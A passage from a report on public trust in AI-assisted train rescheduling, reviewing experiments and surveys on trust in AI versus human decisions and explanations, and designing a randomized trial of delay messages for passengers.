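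The withdrawal made little difference to rescheduling, although critics can fairly say that it left people harmed by AI with different rights in each country. The power to order disclosure would have covered only high-risk systems, and most recommenders are probably not high-risk. The proposal's introductory text also excluded harm caused by a person who had merely taken an AI's advice into account, which would have included a dispatcher who accepted "E first" after eight seconds. The stated reason was that a claimant could trace such harm to a human act.

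## Experiments and surveys on public trust

European law gives the passengers on L no right to know why their train waited, but a railway might tell them anyway if it thought this would earn their trust. Researchers have tested how people react to AI decisions, human oversight and explanations, mostly in other fields such as tax, visas and wind power. The five studies most useful to a railway include one on driverless trains but none on rescheduling.

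### What counts as trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for several measures. Stated trust is what people say when a survey asks, for example, whether the government makes good decisions. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and has done so properly. Acceptance is willingness to support or use a system, and many researchers call it acceptability when people have not yet tried the system. Reliance is how far people depend on a system in practice.

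Passengers' stated trust in a railway can differ from their behaviour. A commuter may rate their trust at two out of seven and still catch the train every morning because there is no other way to get to work. Ticket sales are therefore a poor measure of reliance. A better measure would be whether the commuter accepts a tight connection that the railway's app suggests.

More trust is also not always better. Suppose the tight connection saves 20 minutes when it works and costs 40 when it fails. If it works with probability $p$, a passenger who takes it saves on average

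$$20p-40(1-p)=60p-40$$

minutes, so it is worth taking only if it works more than two times in three. If it works half the time, a message that persuades passengers to take it costs them ten minutes each on average. The misleading explanations in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment did similar damage, because they raised trust in a program that discriminated. A railway should want trust to rise only where its service deserves it, and a trust rating cannot show whether it does.

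All five studies recorded what people said about invented or future systems. None observed reliance.

### People compared with AI

Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,100 people in Hungary about invented decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and financial investment. One randomly assigned group read about decisions that involved a person, and the other read about the same decisions supported by an automated AI system. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more in every field except investment. Across the four fields, AI lowered average trust from about 5.1 points to 4.6.

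The effect was weaker among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality. The researchers did not teach anyone about AI, and people who already like AI may have learned more about it, so this result does not show that teaching people about AI would make them trust it. The transport case concerned buying a car, which has little in common with dispatching. The two groups are also hard to match to a control room, because a dispatcher who follows a program's recommendation both provides human involvement and uses AI support.

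*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a German experiment that tested a combination of that kind. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 people used five-point scales to rate how a region chose sites for wind turbines. The sample matched the population in age, gender and education. In one version, an AI proposed the sites, partly from data on local acceptance. In the other, a citizens' council proposed them. The regional authority approved the sites in both versions.

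| What participants rated | Lead of the human process | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to influence the decision | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Fairness of the process | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood of reaching the goals | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Agreement with the decision | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 |

The intervals in the last three rows are narrow, so a large difference is unlikely. Yet in a separate German survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, only about 15 per cent of people favoured using AI in political decisions. People may dislike the general idea of AI in politics but judge a particular use, with an official in charge, more practically.

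The one clear difference may have little to do with AI. The human process was better than usual because it included a citizens' council, a visible way to take part that few planning processes have. The experiment also had no version in which AI decided alone, so it cannot show how much the official's approval contributed. Participants also saw the two versions as fairly similar, rating the role of technology at 3.6 out of 5 in the AI version and 3.2 in the human one.

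Railway passengers have no say in which of two trains goes first, whether a dispatcher or a program decides, so AI's disadvantage in the first row might largely disappear. The nearest equivalent of the citizens' council would be a passenger panel that advises on the objective function months before any particular train has to wait.

The researchers also tested whether a sense of emergency would make people more willing to accept AI. Half the participants read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, who described energy as a weapon and renewable power as a condition of security. These participants noticed the message, rating the role of a security threat at about 3.4, compared with 2.8 among the others. But the message had no detectable effect on legitimacy or the gap between the two processes. An effect of up to about a quarter of a point remains possible. Many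 participants also probably had security in mind already, because a war and an energy crisis were in the news. Still, a railway that presents AI as the only way out of a punctuality crisis should not rely on urgency to make people accept it.

### Benefits, risks and control

British participants reacted much more strongly to what they read about AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, recruited an online sample of 1,198 people in the UK, balanced by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions of public services, on tax returns, welfare claims and bail, each in one of five randomly chosen versions. One version described human officials doing the work, another described AI doing it faster or more consistently, and the other three described the same benefits of AI but added a risk. After each description, participants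 rated their trust in the government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, both from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI with benefits only | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Benefits, but staff can no longer manage without the AI | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Benefits, but nobody knows how the AI decides | 2.7 | 5.4 |

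Reading only about the benefits raised people's trust by half a point but also made them feel less in control. Trust was about a whole point lower among people who also read about any of the risks, and around two-thirds of them wanted the government to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which efficient AI wins support at first and loses it as people find out what they have given up. However, they compared different people at one moment, so they have not observed this change in anyone.

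The descriptions exaggerated the contrasts. The human officials in the tax version were slow and made careless mistakes, while the AI in the benefits version had no faults. The versions with risks went well beyond a warning, and in one, officials had become "a mere rubber stamp". No version described an AI system with working safeguards, such as reasons for each decision and a quick appeal to a person. The experiment therefore shows how much bad arrangements reduce trust, but it did not test whether good ones would increase it.

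Asking people to compare human and AI decisions can itself change their answers. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a hiring experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters then worried less about discrimination by AI, while those who first thought about AI became more alert to the biases and limits of human decision-makers. A railway could therefore get a more favourable survey result for its software by first reminding passengers that dispatchers decide in about a minute by rule of thumb.

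The size of the effects also depended on the service. In the welfare case, trust fell by a statistically significant amount (0.4 points) only in the version where nobody knew how the AI decided. Welfare claims matter far more to people than a three-minute delay, and bail matters even more, so these figures cannot be used to predict what passengers on L would say.

All three risks have close equivalents in a control room. Dispatchers can lose the skill to solve conflicts themselves, approve advice in eight seconds without a real check, or work with unpublished weights. Passengers who learned of this would be right to trust the railway less. The sensible response is to fix these problems, because a campaign to restore trust would only make passengers rely on a system that had not improved.

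### Passengers and driverless trains

The study closest to railways is *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*, a survey from Europe's Rail. Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues surveyed 519 people in 23 countries between May and September 2025. Participants read about four grades of automation and chose the one they preferred.

| Grade | How the train runs | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
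| 1 | A driver drives | 10% |
| 2 | The train drives itself, with a driver in the cab | 36% |
| 3 | No driver, but staff on board | 47% |
| 4 | No staff needed on board | 7% |

On a separate question, 53 per cent did not mind whether a person or a computer drove, 35 per cent preferred a person and 12 per cent a computer. Average support for introducing driverless trains was 3.6 out of 5.

The researchers also looked for attitudes that went together with support. They report odds ratios, which show how many times higher or lower the odds of stronger support are for each extra point on another rating. The ratio was 1.84 for the importance of reliable service, so if a person's chance of stronger support were 50 per cent, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 65 per cent. People who attached more importance to having staff on board were less supportive (0.60), while those who valued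 screens and remote help as a substitute were more supportive (1.44).

These are associations from a single survey, and the researchers found them by searching through many possible predictors. Nearly half the participants lived in southern Europe and only 40 in the north. The average age was 37, and 61 per cent were men. Unpaid volunteers answered some of the main questions differently from paid participants, so a railway that surveys only the passengers who choose to respond could be misled.

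The preference for grades 2 and 3 does not necessarily mean that passengers also want a dispatcher to approve an AI's decisions, because staff on a train do more than supervise a machine. Borsci and colleagues cite French interviews in which people associated unstaffed trains with feeling abandoned in a medical emergency or when they feared for their safety. A dispatcher in a distant control room cannot reassure them in the same way.

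People in those interviews also doubted that remote supervisors would pay attention, because they might be busy with several trains at once. This worry does apply to rescheduling, since a dispatcher may be handling several conflicts at once. Telling passengers that "a person checks every decision" may therefore not satisfy those who wonder how many decisions that person has to check.

The earlier railway research that the survey reviews also concerns driverless trains. Outside railways, *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) compares air traffic control with driving. Air traffic control resembles dispatching in that one person directs many vehicles, but a controller's mistake can cause a collision. On most railways, the interlocking would prevent a dispatcher's mistake from causing one, so people might reasonably judge a dispatcher's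 software less strictly.

### Access to the code or a reason for the decision

Unlike these experiments, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) gave an explanation to some participants and withheld it from others. It also separated explainability from accessibility, meaning that outsiders can inspect the algorithm. Participants read about either a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or suspected welfare fraud, where they have more.

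In the original study, explanations made the decisions seem more trustworthy, while access to the algorithm had little effect. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Explanations helped again, which suggests that their benefit is not limited to one country, but this time access to the algorithm also had an effect.

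Passengers might think better of a railway that let a regulator or a rival train company read its dispatching program's code, even though few passengers would read it themselves. This could be why access to the code helped in one study and not in the other.

Both scenarios involved bad news, as a delay does. But a visa refusal concerns one person, who has applied for something and can often correct the application. An explanation may matter less to passengers on L, who did not apply for anything and will not get to work sooner if they know the reason. People may also rate an explained decision higher just because it comes with more words and seems more polite. The contrast between a generic reason and a specific one would help to settle that.

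### Two accounts of how trust forms

One account is that people trust a decision when they understand it. Grimmelikhuijsen starts from the theory of procedural fairness, in which people care about how an authority treats them as well as what they get. If this theory is right, a good explanation should increase trust even when the outcome is bad. For example, a passenger who misses a connection should think better of a railway that explained why it held the train.

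According to the other account, trust comes from reliable service and from institutions that answer for their mistakes. Most people cannot explain how an aircraft stays in the air, but they fly because crashes are rare and investigators look into each one. On this view, explaining a delay does little for trust if the train is late again the next day.

The explanation experiments are the best evidence for the first account, because researchers controlled who received a reason and the main result was replicated. The British signallers who felt they understood ARS also trusted it more, but they had watched it work for years, so their trust may have come from experience rather than from being given reasons.

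More studies support the second account, but most of that support is indirect. In the British experiment, AI that was only fast and consistent raised trust in the government, though the tax and welfare descriptions contained nothing about how it reached its decisions. In the survey on driverless trains, people who cared most about reliability were the most supportive. Participants in BritainThinks's focus groups after the 2018 timetable collapse were less interested in who was to blame than in hearing that services would improve.

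In Hungary, people who had more trust in parliament, the legal system, the police and political parties also had more trust in the decisions they read about. Each extra point of institutional trust went with about 0.2 points more trust in the decision, in all four fields, whether or not AI was involved. A difference of two to three points in institutional trust thus went with as large a difference in trust in the decision as there was between decisions by a person and by AI. In Germany, people who trusted politicians more found the choice of wind power sites more legitimate. Attitudes to wind power had a much larger effect on whether people agreed with the decision than the use of AI did. Some people give high ratings to everything, which would produce a link between trust in institutions and ratings of decisions even without real trust in the institutions.

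The British experiment does not show which account is right, because people seem to treat a secretive system and an unaccountable one as much the same thing. One version described AI that nobody understood and another described decisions that were hard to challenge, and the two reduced trust almost equally. In a trial run with 301 other people, those who read that nobody knew how the AI decided also became less confident that they could challenge a decision (by 0.80 points, against 0.90 for the version about challenges). Those who read about weak appeals also concluded that decisions were hard to scrutinise.

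The two accounts may be connected in another way, since passengers might value a reason chiefly as a sign that somebody at the railway is prepared to justify what it does. In that case, an explanation would raise trust only as long as passengers believed that a real organisation took responsibility for it.

*The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2021) examines the difficulties governments face when they answer criticism of algorithms with explanations. In rescheduling, one difficulty is that passengers may disagree about the rule itself. If some think a late long-distance train should go first and others think a punctual train should, an explanation only tells them which rule was applied. Those who disagree with that rule may understand the decision perfectly and trust the railway less. They would need a fair way to get the rule reviewed.

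Current evidence suggests that a railway can somewhat improve passengers' opinion of a single decision by giving a reason for it. Relying on reasons to make up for poor service would be risky, because no study has followed people through a series of decisions that went well or badly for them.

### An experiment on a real railway

A railway could test the accounts through its app. It would ask regular passengers on a busy line to take part for three months and randomly assign each one to a type of delay message. Every participant would receive the same forecast and compensation information at the same moment. The simplest design would compare messages that give no reason, a generic reason, or a contrastive reason along with the name of the body responsible.

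If the contrastive message did best in that design, researchers would not know whether the comparison between the trains or the name of the responsible body had made the difference, which is what the two accounts disagree about. Adding a fourth group solves this problem.

| Group | Message to passengers on L |
|---|---|
| No reason | Your train will be about 3 minutes late. |
| Generic reason | The same, with "because of heavy traffic ahead" |
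| Generic reason and named body | The same generic reason, with the name of the infrastructure manager and a link to question the decision |
| Contrastive reason and named body | "A late express is going first. Holding it would have delayed it by 4 minutes." The name and link are the same. |

The difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of an answerable body, and the difference between the third and fourth would measure the effect of the contrastive reason. The link has to lead to a proper reply within a few days, or the trial would test only the appearance of accountability. The contrastive message must also be true, so the software should fill it in from the dispatching program's comparison and use the generic reason when no comparison exists. Staff would have to exclude holds without a comparison from every group, or the fourth group would contain a different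 mix of delays from the others.

Outcomes need to be defined as carefully as messages. The outcome could count as good if L reached the next station in time for its connection, and bad if it did not. The railway should judge this from the trains' recorded times and not from what passengers did, since a message might make somebody run for the connection. Everyone on the same train then has the same outcome, whatever message they received, so comparing the groups within each train stays fair.

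The accounts predict different results.

| Comparison | If explanation builds trust | If service and answerable institutions build trust |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a named body | Little change | Trust rises, most of all after bad outcomes |
| Replacing a generic reason with a contrastive one | Trust rises, even after bad outcomes | Little change |
| Reliable and unreliable trains after three months | Well-explained delays do much less harm | Trust follows punctuality in every group |

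The last comparison is weaker than the others because the railway cannot assign reliable trains at random. Passengers on an unreliable line may differ from those on a reliable one, so the researchers should look at how each person's trust changes during the trial.

For trust itself, participants could answer one question on a seven-point scale the day after a delay and again at the end. If $\sigma$ is the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth finding, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

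$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Trust ratings in the British experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points at the usual level of significance, a trial would need about 490 people in each group, or roughly 2,000 in total. That difference is half the effect of promising efficient AI in the British experiment. Testing whether a message works differently after good and bad outcomes would take about four times as many people, or 8,000, even if both outcomes were equally common. A large railway could recruit that many, but a small one might have to run the trial for longer and use several delays per person.

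Complaints are harder to interpret. A named body and a link make it easier to complain, so complaints might rise in the groups that trust the railway most. They are also rare. If one delay in a thousand led to a complaint, 8,000 passengers with twenty delays each would send only 160. Reading the complaints would be more informative than counting them, because it could show whether people who had received the contrastive reason objected to something the railway could change, such as the rule that put the express first.

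The existing studies did not observe reliance, but the trial could do so by recording passengers' choices. The app could offer tight connections along with slower, safer alternatives. The railway's records show which connections usually work. With the times in the earlier example, passengers should take the tight connections that succeed more than two times in three and avoid the rest. A message that led passengers to take more of the reliable connections would have done some good. If they also took more of the unreliable ones, the message would have created unwarranted trust as well.

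The participants should be people who regularly travel on trains like L, because other people may misjudge what those passengers will accept. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that welfare recipients rejected AI decisions more often than other people did, even when using AI would have meant a faster answer. People who weren't on welfare overestimated how willing recipients would be to trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Managers who drive to work may similarly misjudge commuters on a slow train.

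Finally, the trial could include decisions that turned out to be wrong. The day after a hold, analysts could rerun the conflict with what actually happened to find the cases where L should have gone first. The railway could then tell a random half of the affected passengers that it had made the wrong choice and what it would change. If trust depends on answerable institutions, the admission should do little harm to trust and might even increase it. If passengers instead trust the railway less after learning the truth, the railway will be tempted to stop telling them, and a regulator would have a reason to make disclosure compulsory.
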